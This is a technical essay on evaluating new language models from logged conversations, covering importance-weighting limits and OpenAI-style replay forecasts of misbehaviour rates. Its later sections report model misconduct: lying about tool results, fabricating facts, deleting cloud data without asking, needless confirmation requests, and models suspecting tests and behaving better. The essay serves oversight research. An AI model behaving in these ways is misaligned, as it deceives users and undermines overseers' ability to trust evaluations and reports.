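The differences can be too small for a reader to notice. Suppose the old model is equally likely to write either of two words. If the new model chooses the first word 57% of the time, the divergence at that token is 0.01 nats. At 66%, it is 0.05 nats. Over a 400-token reply, averages of 0.01 and 0.05 nats per token add up to 4 and 20 nats.

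### The number of records a divergence requires

By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of about $e^L$ records, 4 nats require about 55 and 20 nats about 485 million. Their bound for plain weighting shows why the rule needs log weights to cluster around $L$. With $n = e^{L+t}$ records,

$$E\,\big|\hat V - V\big| \;\le\; c\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log w > L + t/2)}\right)$$

where $c$ is the root mean square of the outcome under the new model, and the probability on the right is also taken under the new model. The first term shrinks as the sample grows past $e^L$. The second is small only if log weights rarely rise far above their average. A matching result in the other direction says that a sample well below $e^L$ fails if log weights rarely fall far below it.

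The figure is a rough estimate. If log weights roughly follow a normal distribution, their variance must be $2L$. When $L$ is 20, the standard deviation is 6.3 nats, a factor of about 550 in either direction. Even the low end of that range, around 900,000 records, is nine times the size of the log in the running example. The estimate gets relatively tighter as replies lengthen because, if tokens are roughly independent, $L$ grows in proportion to length and the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

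Self-normalising doesn't help, since Chatterjee and Diaconis found that this estimator needs essentially the same number of records. With too few, a developer could estimate that none of the new model's replies would be very unlike the old model's when nearly all of them would be.

In the running example, the log weights don't cluster. Suppose the old model answers one dosage question in 10,000, the new model answers half of them, and the two are otherwise identical. The average log weight over all traffic is only 0.31 nats, and by that average two records would be enough. But the log weight is 0 for 92% of the new model's responses, −0.7 for another 4%, and 8.5 for the dosage answers. For rare events, a separate theorem in the same paper uses the divergence from the old model to the new model's behaviour *given* the event. For dosage answers it gives 125,000 records, which is how many conversations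 the old model needs on average to produce one such answer.

Even the easy case, at 4 nats, requires many more records when the outcome is rare. By the rare-event theorem, if one reply in 1,000 ends badly and those replies have typical weights, the requirement rises from 55 records to about 55,000.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived a similar limit without assuming that the log weights cluster. However unevenly an analyst weights $n$ records, the weighted sample can't diverge from the unweighted one by more than $\log n$ nats, so the log contains too little information about a new model that diverges from the old one by more than that. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is 11.5 nats, or 0.029 nats per token over 400 tokens. Ten times as many conversations would raise it by 2.3 nats, or 0.006 per token.

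### Strict overlap as a budget

D'Amour and colleagues proved that strict overlap limits the total divergence between two groups. They were considering the recorded characteristics of treated and untreated people, but their result can also be applied to text, with tokens in place of characteristics and which model wrote the text in place of the treatment.

Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of old and new replies to the same prompts. A floor of $\eta$ then means that, for any prompt and reply, the chance that each model was the author is at least $\eta$. With a floor of 1%, every importance weight lies between 1/99 and 99. For groups of equal size, the bound on the divergence is

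$$L \;\le\; (1 - 2\eta)\,\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \;=\; 0.98 \times \log 99 \;\approx\; 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

The bound is 4.5 nats regardless of the reply's length, so the two models can differ less per token in a longer reply. The average difference can be at most 0.011 nats per token over 400 tokens and 0.001 over 4,000. Evaluating a single policy requires only the upper limit on the weights, but dropping the lower limit raises the bound only slightly. If no weight exceeds 99, the average log weight can't exceed $\log 99$, which is 4.6.

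The cap on a classifier's accuracy also applies to text, so with a floor of 1%, no classifier could tell the two models' replies apart more than 99% of the time. A developer who has both models can use the best possible classifier, which calculates each reply's probability under both models and picks the one that gives the higher probability. The last column below estimates how often this classifier would be right, assuming normally distributed log weights.

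| Divergence per token | Total over 400 tokens | Records needed | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 4 nats | about 55 | 92% |
| 0.03 nats | 12 nats | about 163,000 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 nats | 20 nats | about 485 million | 99.9% |

### A test on real replies

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried reweighting on whole replies and expected it to work. They took 5,000 opening messages in English from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before the user's message. They compared it with four new policies:

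- a clone, which was the same model with the same prompt and a different random seed;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- the 70B model with a different system prompt, which told it to imagine parallel universes and choose the reply that would most improve the user's life;
- the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

They dropped 39 prompts because they couldn't get usable probabilities for them, which left 4,961 with a reply from all five policies. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and the benchmark treated these scores as the truth. A cheaper model also scored every reply, and all but one of the 13 estimators first adjusted its scores to match a sample of GPT-5's. Running every combination of estimator, five sample sizes, five shares of GPT-5 labels and 50 random seeds gave 16,250 runs. The benchmark therefore tests whether an estimator can recover GPT-5's scores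 and provides no evidence about what the replies led to.

Landesberg and Narayan measured how often each estimator ranked two policies correctly, where guessing would be right half the time. Self-normalised weighting was right 38% of the time, or 47% after they smoothed the weights. The best estimator, at 94%, scored fresh replies from each new policy and used no weights. Doubly robust estimators, which combined fresh replies with weighted logs, did about as well with smoothed weights but were right only 78% of the time without smoothing. The researchers concluded that the logged replies added noise to the information the fresh replies already supplied.

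The raw weights ranged from about $10^{-130}$ to $10^{2}$. The table gives the diagnostics that Landesberg and Narayan calculated for each new policy.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged replies typical of the new policy | Inflation of standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
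| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

The last two columns come from a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted estimate. Choose some region $R$ of prompts and replies, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the new policy's behaviour that falls there and $\beta$ the share of the old model's. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2_R}$$

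where $\sigma_R$ is the least noise in the outcome anywhere in the region. The term $\chi^2_R$, a chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two models behave inside it. The middle factor is large when few logged replies fall where the new policy spends most of its time.

Landesberg and Narayan chose the region by the probability that the new policy gives a reply's tokens on average. The region contains the 90% of the new policy's own replies that score highest on this measure, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. They call the share of logged replies that fall in the region *target-typicality coverage*. If the two models were identical, coverage would be 90%. They advise against relying on logged replies when coverage is below 70%, a threshold that only the clone passed.

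Coverage is a small part of the problem. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the middle factor inflates the standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1 for the three non-clone policies. Most of the 24- to 61-fold inflation must therefore come from differences inside the region. The policy with the different system prompt had the best coverage of the three but the worst inflation. A developer who checked only whether logged replies were typical of the new model could easily be too optimistic.

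### Why smoothing makes the effective sample size misleading

Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% to between 82% and 95% for those three policies, but the rankings were still no better than chance. This can happen because smoothing replaces each reply's weight with one that depends only on the cheap judge's score and either only rises or only falls as the score rises. It can also blend in a constant weight of 1, and by default it caps the variance of the weights at 1. When weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of records divided by one plus the variance, so the cap guarantees at least 50% however different the two models are.

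If an analyst set every weight to 1, the effective sample size would be 100%, and the estimate would be the old model's average score. The smoothed weights come close to this. An effective sample size of 95% corresponds to weights with a standard deviation of only 0.22, which can't move the estimate far from that average. The new policies therefore get similar estimates, and their ranking depends on noise.

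This would also explain why smoothing appeared to improve accuracy so much, reducing the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure excludes the unhelpful policy. The other policies scored around 0.75, so an estimate near the old model's average would be nearly right for each of them but would not show how they rank.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the usual reason for trusting the effective sample size: it is roughly $n/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the distribution that produced the records and the one the weights are meant to represent. This approximation holds when the weights are the true ratios. Smoothed weights represent a different distribution, much closer to the old model, so a high effective sample size means only that the old model covers that distribution well.

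Giving replies with similar scores a shared weight is reasonable when the log holds enough informative records to average over. Here, the raw weights reduced the 4,961 records to an effective sample of between 20 and 35. The lower bound on the standard error also applies to estimates that use the true weights. Smoothing can bring the noise below that bound, but it biases the estimate towards the old model.

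### Were the probabilities to blame?

The clone's raw effective sample size suggests another explanation for the failure, which is error in the measured probabilities. The clone and the old model are the same model, so every weight should have been exactly 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan got their probabilities by teacher forcing, which means feeding a finished reply back through a model and reading off each token's probability. They used a commercial hosting service, and they suspect mismatched tokenisation, rounding, and a service that returns different numbers for the same input. If errors in a reply's total log-probability were normally distributed, a standard deviation of only 1.2 nats would be enough to cut the effective sample size to 26%.

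Landesberg and Narayan accept that they can't cleanly separate bad probabilities from poor overlap. They argue that if bad probabilities were the only problem, smoothing should have improved the rankings more than it did. That argument is weak, because smoothing pulls every estimate towards the old model's average regardless of why the raw weights were erratic.

Their simulation is better evidence because it uses exact weights. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a few common tokens and many rare ones, and shifted the new policy towards higher-reward tokens by a small, medium or large amount. For the medium and large shifts, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The error of the weighted estimate grew 20- to 50-fold, from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error from fresh samples stayed near 0.01 at every length. With the small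 shift, the weighted estimate's error stayed much closer to the error from fresh samples.

So length alone is enough to make reweighting fail, even when the probabilities are correct. The simulation is artificial, though, because the outcome depended only on the first token. An analyst who knew this could have weighted by that token's probability and ignored the other 399. In real replies, nobody knows in advance which tokens affect the outcome. Methods that compare replies by meaning try to avoid this problem by treating different wordings of the same answer as one action.

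### Sampling settings that create exact zeros

Landesberg and Narayan sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded no tokens. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Many systems use settings that exclude some tokens, and then even literal overlap fails.

At a temperature of zero, the older model always writes its most probable next token. Its log therefore supports an estimate for the new model only where the new model would write exactly the same text.

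Top-p sampling is less extreme. At each step, the system keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, such as 0.95. It discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. A reply containing even one discarded token has zero probability under the old system. Suppose each token the new model picks has an independent 1 in 200 chance of being one the old system would have discarded. Then only 13% of the new model's 400-token replies could have come from the old system, so the unsupported share would be 87% and the divergence would be infinite.

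A developer may not see this in the weights. Suppose the old system used top-p sampling, keeping tokens with a combined probability of 99% at each step, and the new system is the same model with top-p sampling switched off. If the log records the model's probabilities from before tokens were discarded, the two systems appear identical: every weight is 1, so the mean weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100%. Yet only 1.8% of the new system's 400-token replies could have appeared in the log. The propensities are correct only if the log records the probabilities the old system sampled from, after any discarding and rescaling.

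### Products over a series of decisions

The same multiplication occurs when each action is simple but there are many in a row. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to recommend treatment for sepsis patients in intensive care. Every four hours, the model chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. The researchers avoided the problem of free text by restricting the model to tokens that stood for valid doses, which gave them the exact probability of each of the 25 actions.

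They still had to evaluate whole stays, since the only outcome was whether the patient survived. The 500 test patients had 4,787 treatment steps, nearly ten each, and a stay's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Pei and colleagues warn that such products can concentrate on a few patients. By Sanz-Alonso's limit, 500 stays can represent a divergence of at most 6.2 nats, or about 0.65 per decision. Their system sampled eight candidate treatments from a model trained to imitate clinicians and picked the one with the best predicted outcome. That selection alone can move the policy up to 1.2 nats per decision away from the imitating model.

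They capped the weight at each step at 20, but ten steps at the cap would still multiply to about ten trillion, so their main estimate was doubly robust. On a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, discounted for time, the new policy scored 0.214 higher than an estimated version of the clinicians' own policy (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). A second method, which used only predicted outcomes, gave a consistent result. This is weaker support than it seems, because both estimates used the same fitted predictions, and the doubly robust estimate relies mostly on those predictions where few patients carry much weight.

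### Where reweighting still works

Reweighting whole replies is feasible when the new model is nearly identical to the old one. With 400-token replies, that means a divergence of around 0.01 nats per token or less, like the small shift in the simulation. Few updates are likely to be that small. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, one policy was the old model with a different system prompt, and three sentences of new instructions cut the raw effective sample size to 0.6%.

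Short outputs leave more overlap. If a model labels a message as spam or not spam in five tokens, a divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 0.25 nats. Landesberg and Narayan also expect reweighting to remain usable for short outputs and for choices between tools.

Long replies can also be manageable if the models differ in only one respect. D'Amour and colleagues show that when a summary of the record contains everything that distinguishes the two groups, overlap in that summary is enough. If the text generator stays the same and only the rule for calling a tool changes, the tool choice is that summary. The token probabilities for the rest of the reply cancel, so the weights are a moderate 0.625 and 2.5, as in the running example, however long the text is.

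A developer with access to both models can measure the divergence before reweighting anything. This takes a few hundred replies from the new model and the probability of each reply under both systems, calculated with each system's actual sampling settings. The average of the log weights estimates $L$, and their spread shows whether the $e^L$ rule applies. Because these replies come from the new model, they can include text that the old one would almost never have written, which no statistic calculated from the old logs can capture. A single reply with zero probability under the old system proves that overlap has failed.

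## Regenerating responses from logged conversations

Measuring the divergence between two models already takes a few hundred fresh replies from the new model. A developer who can generate a few hundred thousand can replay real traffic through the new model and grade its replies directly. This approach ranked policies best in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark.

OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues set it out in five steps:

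1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write one response to each of these prefixes, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each, and record the share of responses that each grader flags. These shares are the forecasts.
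5. If the model is released, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare.

The search comes before the freeze because a developer can forecast only the behaviours on the list. The last step checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came. The first step samples messages rather than whole conversations, so all the rates are per response, and long conversations count for more than short ones.

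The method grew out of *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of the earlier post's misalignment categories.

### Overlap moves from responses to prefixes

Let $g(x,a)$ be 1 if a grader flags response $a$ in context $x$ and 0 if not. With $n$ logged prefixes and one new response to each, the replay estimate is a plain average:

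$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i, a_i), \qquad x_i \sim D_{\text{old}},\quad a_i \sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of prefixes in the old model's traffic. The formula doesn't use the old model's probabilities for its responses, so it doesn't matter if some of them are zero. It also has no importance weights, so it avoids the very high variance they cause when replies are long. The sampling error is that of an ordinary proportion, however different the two models are.

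In the running example, suppose 2% of the new dosage answers are bad and a grader can recognise every bad outcome from the text. Replaying all 100,000 conversations would give an estimate near the true rate of 0.31%, with a 95% interval of about 0.28% to 0.34%. Plain weighting gave 0.23%. Replay also doesn't need to assume that the old model's tool calls and answers are a fair guide to the new model's, because the new model generates all of them.

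What the developer wants, though, is the rate over the prefixes that the new model will meet, $D_{\text{new}}$. Write $m(x)$ for the chance that the new model misbehaves in context $x$. Then

$$r(\text{new}) = E_{x \sim D_{\text{new}}}[m(x)] = E_{x \sim D_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{D_{\text{new}}(x)}{D_{\text{old}}(x)}\,m(x)\right]$$

The second equality applies the reweighting argument to prefixes instead of responses. It requires overlap in prefixes, meaning that any prefix that can occur under the new model must have had a positive probability of occurring in the logs. Replay as OpenAI practises it also treats every ratio as 1. When overlap holds, the resulting error is exactly the covariance, over old traffic, between the ratio and $m(x)$. A change in the mix of conversations therefore causes error only if the new model behaves unusually well or badly in the conversations that become more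 common.

Dosage questions could easily be such a case, because people might ask more of them once they learn that the new model answers them. If their share rose from 8% to 12%, the true rate would be 0.34%, but replaying the old logs would still give 0.31%. This error is small compared with the one that replay removes. If a kind of conversation is absent from the logs, however, there is no ratio to correct and no conversation to replay.

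### The study of the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning versions of four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

| Deployment | Dates of sampled traffic | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
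| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

With four deployments, the researchers could make three forecasts, each by running a model on prefixes from its predecessor's logged conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at the traffic they would check it against.

Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour were disallowed content, such as sexual content, hate, or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The grader was a version of GPT-5.

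Across the 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

The correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will score well. For example, GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses and gave unsafe help with self-harm in fewer than 4. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with the outcome, and the previous model's rates, used as a forecast, have a correlation of 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

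### Predicting the direction of change

Replay's most favourable result is in predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually judges this using "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These evaluations cover only nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three releases give 27 changes on which to compare the two methods. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

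Three of the six misses by challenging prompts were ties rather than predictions in the wrong direction. All three were on extremism, where no model had given an unsafe response to any of the test prompts, so the test could not detect a change that appeared in real traffic. This is a weakness of a small, fixed test set. Replay's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a decrease but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

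On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and challenging prompts 9. All of replay's advantage comes from the large changes, but before release a developer knows only the size of the forecast change, not the actual one. Going by the published figures, replay forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them, which is still a useful signal. Both errors concerned GPT-5.2. Replay predicted clear falls in violent wrongdoing and graphic violence, but violent wrongdoing rose by about a quarter and graphic violence hardly changed.

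Only 4 of the 13 large changes occurred with GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts fixed in advance. Replay predicted all 4 correctly, while challenging prompts predicted 2. Across all 20 categories, including those with no challenging prompts, replay correctly predicted 84% of large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the 92% figure as its headline result but omitted both the fact that it covers only nine categories and the comparison with the previous model's rates.

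### The preregistered tests

That comparison was the study's primary hypothesis. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues publicly registered three predictions: replay would forecast its rates better than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue, replay would forecast them better than challenging prompts would, and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses.

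They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is higher the less probable the forecast made the observed counts. To test a difference between two methods, they went through every possible combination of signs for the per-category differences and calculated how often a difference that large would arise if the signs were random. A small $p$ means that random signs would rarely produce such a large advantage for replay.

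The first forecasts date from 6 March 2026, before the model's release. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. They kept the same categories, time window, scoring rule and tests. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind to them.

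After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, and both corrections made replay look worse. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had made a programming error in the challenging-prompts estimates.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20 categories, $p$ = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, $p$ = 0.13 |
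| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | better in 12 of 20, $p$ = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, $p$ = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | better in 11 of 20, $p$ = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, $p$ = 0.047 |

Replay did not beat the no-change forecast at any stage, and in the final analysis its average score was slightly worse. Its advantage over challenging prompts was only just significant at the 5% level, and Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts finished before release beat neither baseline at that level. Those forecasts came from a cruder simulation, so they may understate what the current one can do, but they are the only ones a developer could have used to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

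The challenging-prompts baseline was also easier to beat on rates than it might seem. Such prompts don't give a deployment rate directly, so the researchers used the three earlier models to fit a line for each category from test results to real rates. A line fitted to only three points is unreliable. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0. That category and sexual content account for about three-quarters of replay's total advantage.

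The third prediction held, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. This test relies on the assumption that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this assumption is a single case, a habit called calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1 and that the audit would have caught in simulation.

### Why a no-change forecast is hard to beat

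The no-change forecast uses no information about the new model, so its only error is the amount by which the rate changes. Replay uses that information, but it adds errors from imperfect simulation and a changing mix of prompts. If replay is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, it will tend to be less accurate than the no-change forecast wherever the true rate changes by less than that.

The GPT-5.4 results fit this account. Replay came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

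| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Replay was most useful for predicting how often the new model would lie about tools. That rate more than tripled, and a developer who relied on the previous model's figure would have had no warning. Replay did poorly on fabricated facts. It forecast that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

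Fabricated facts and lying about tools largely decided the primary test. For a given proportional error, the scoring rule's penalty grows with the rate, so an error in a category at 300 per 100,000 is penalised a hundred times as much as the same proportional error at 3. Replay lost overall, but it would have come out ahead without fabricated facts and would have been more than twice as far behind without lying about tools. Because the result depends so heavily on these two categories, the test is weak evidence in either direction. It doesn't show that replay is useless, but it gives no support to the claim that replay forecasts are generally more accurate than last time's rates.

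The previous model's rates also have an advantage that is easy to overlook. They come from the real product, with its real tools and settings, so they contain no simulation error. A developer can combine the two sources by replaying both models on the same prefixes and applying the simulated change to the old model's measured rate:

$$\hat r_{\text{ratio}} = r_{\text{real}}(\text{old}) \times \frac{\hat r_{\text{sim}}(\text{new})}{\hat r_{\text{sim}}(\text{old})}$$

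Any distortion that multiplies both simulated rates by the same factor cancels in the ratio. For the nine GPT-5.4 categories where Williams and colleagues publish the necessary figures, the median error is about 1.25 with the ratio, against 1.5 for replay alone and 1.4 for assuming no change. Nine categories are too few to establish which method is most accurate, and the ratio did worse than plain replay on four of them. The ratio also can't help with a behaviour that only one of the models shows in simulation.

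OpenAI has since moved partway towards this. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in July, compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both simulations cancel out. For example, it predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The significance tests behind such findings use a 10% threshold and don't correct for the number of categories, so some of the findings could be due to chance.

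### From experiment to routine use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included replay estimates and described the pipeline as "still experimental", with biases that were sometimes significant. By July, OpenAI had reported median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour when it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic. These errors measure how faithful the simulation is, but they don't test a forecast of a new model's behaviour, because the original and replayed conversations use the same model and prompts.

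The fifth step has been the hardest to keep up. According to the same card, OpenAI changed the simulation so much after making its GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with measurements taken after release. Improving the method between releases is sensible, but each improvement can prevent a test of the previous version. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old graders and settings and running them once more after release.

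OpenAI also replays its employees' coding sessions, which involve many tool calls, with another model imitating the tools' responses. On this traffic, the simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase in serious misaligned actions over GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A gap this wide on the same tasks is very unlikely to be sampling noise. OpenAI cautions that employees' sessions differ from customers' and treats the result as evidence about risk inside the company.

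### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replay should be less prone to this problem because its prompts come from real users.

Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether a conversation was a test. The copies classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 99% of the conversations in each group of conventional evaluations. In most of the real conversations misclassified as tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

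The later coding replays are less reassuring, because OpenAI found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may come from Astra being more suspicious in general. Measuring Astra's rate in real use would help show how much of the gap comes from the replays themselves. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks, though this check would miss suspicion that the models did not express.

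### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders, who have no access to a developer's logs, can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the last response in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

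The average error for replay from WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replay from recent ChatGPT logs. The models and graders were the same, so the difference reflects how poorly the old public prompts represent current use. With an error of that size, an outsider can distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1 response in 300 from one that occurs in 1 in 10,000, but can't tell whether a behaviour has become 50% more common in a new release. WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a given category 63.9% of the time, a little better than guessing.

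Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a log-scale correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. Errors were about 37 times larger on six categories tied to tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, than on the rest. A failure of prefix overlap would produce this pattern, since WildChat consists mostly of brief chats. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

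The graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This agreement is striking because Petri is designed to find rare, serious misconduct, while most WildChat prompts are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour,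 or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although switching to another OpenAI model as judge barely changed the ranking.

Outsiders cannot tell how accurate such rates are for another company's models. The error of 2.44 is known only because OpenAI compared the WildChat results with its own private traffic. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Williams and colleagues urge other developers to run the same comparison.

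### The missing reaction

Replay produces the response $a$ and the grader judges it, but the outcome $y$ never occurs. If 80 of the new dosage answers stated an unsafe dose, the developer couldn't tell how many people would have followed the advice, asked a pharmacist first, or then asked something more dangerous.

The user reactions in the logs are to the old model's replies, so they can't be used to rate the new model's. A thumbs-up or a follow-up message such as "that's wrong" refers to the old answer, which is why the first step deletes everything after the chosen prompt. If Ozolcer and Bae had replayed their health coach's conversations with a new model, they would have had 350 new replies and no star ratings for them.

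A developer could have another model play the user and continue the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of what the model writes. Simulation also wouldn't show the developer whether the model's advice did any harm, because a simulated user can write a plausible next message but can't take medicine and have a reaction to it.

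## Whether old conversations represent the new model's conversations

Replay has the new model write only one reply per conversation. If the chosen prompt is a user's fifth message, the old model wrote the four earlier replies, and the user was responding to them. In deployment the new model would write all five replies, and the user might ask different questions. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) separates static evaluation, where the history doesn't depend on the model under test, from interactive tasks, where each reply affects what the model sees next. Replay is a static evaluation used to forecast behaviour in interactive deployment.

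A developer can't fix this by running the new model through all of a user's logged messages in order. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversation, avoids that procedure because a recorded follow-up may make no sense once the model's first answer differs from the original. For example, a user who wrote "the second one, please" was choosing from the old model's list, and the new model may not have given the same list.

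### How the prefixes diverge

Let $u_s$ be the user's message at turn $s$, $a_s$ the reply to it, and $x_s$ the prefix ending in $u_s$. The probability that a conversation reaches a particular prefix at turn $t$ is

$$P(x_t) = p(u_1)\prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_s \mid x_s)\; p(u_{s+1} \mid x_s, a_s)$$

where $\pi$ describes the model and $p$ describes the users. Assume that first messages stay the same, and that users react to a given reply in the same way whichever model wrote it, including whether they stop there. The user terms then cancel:

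$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_t)} = \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

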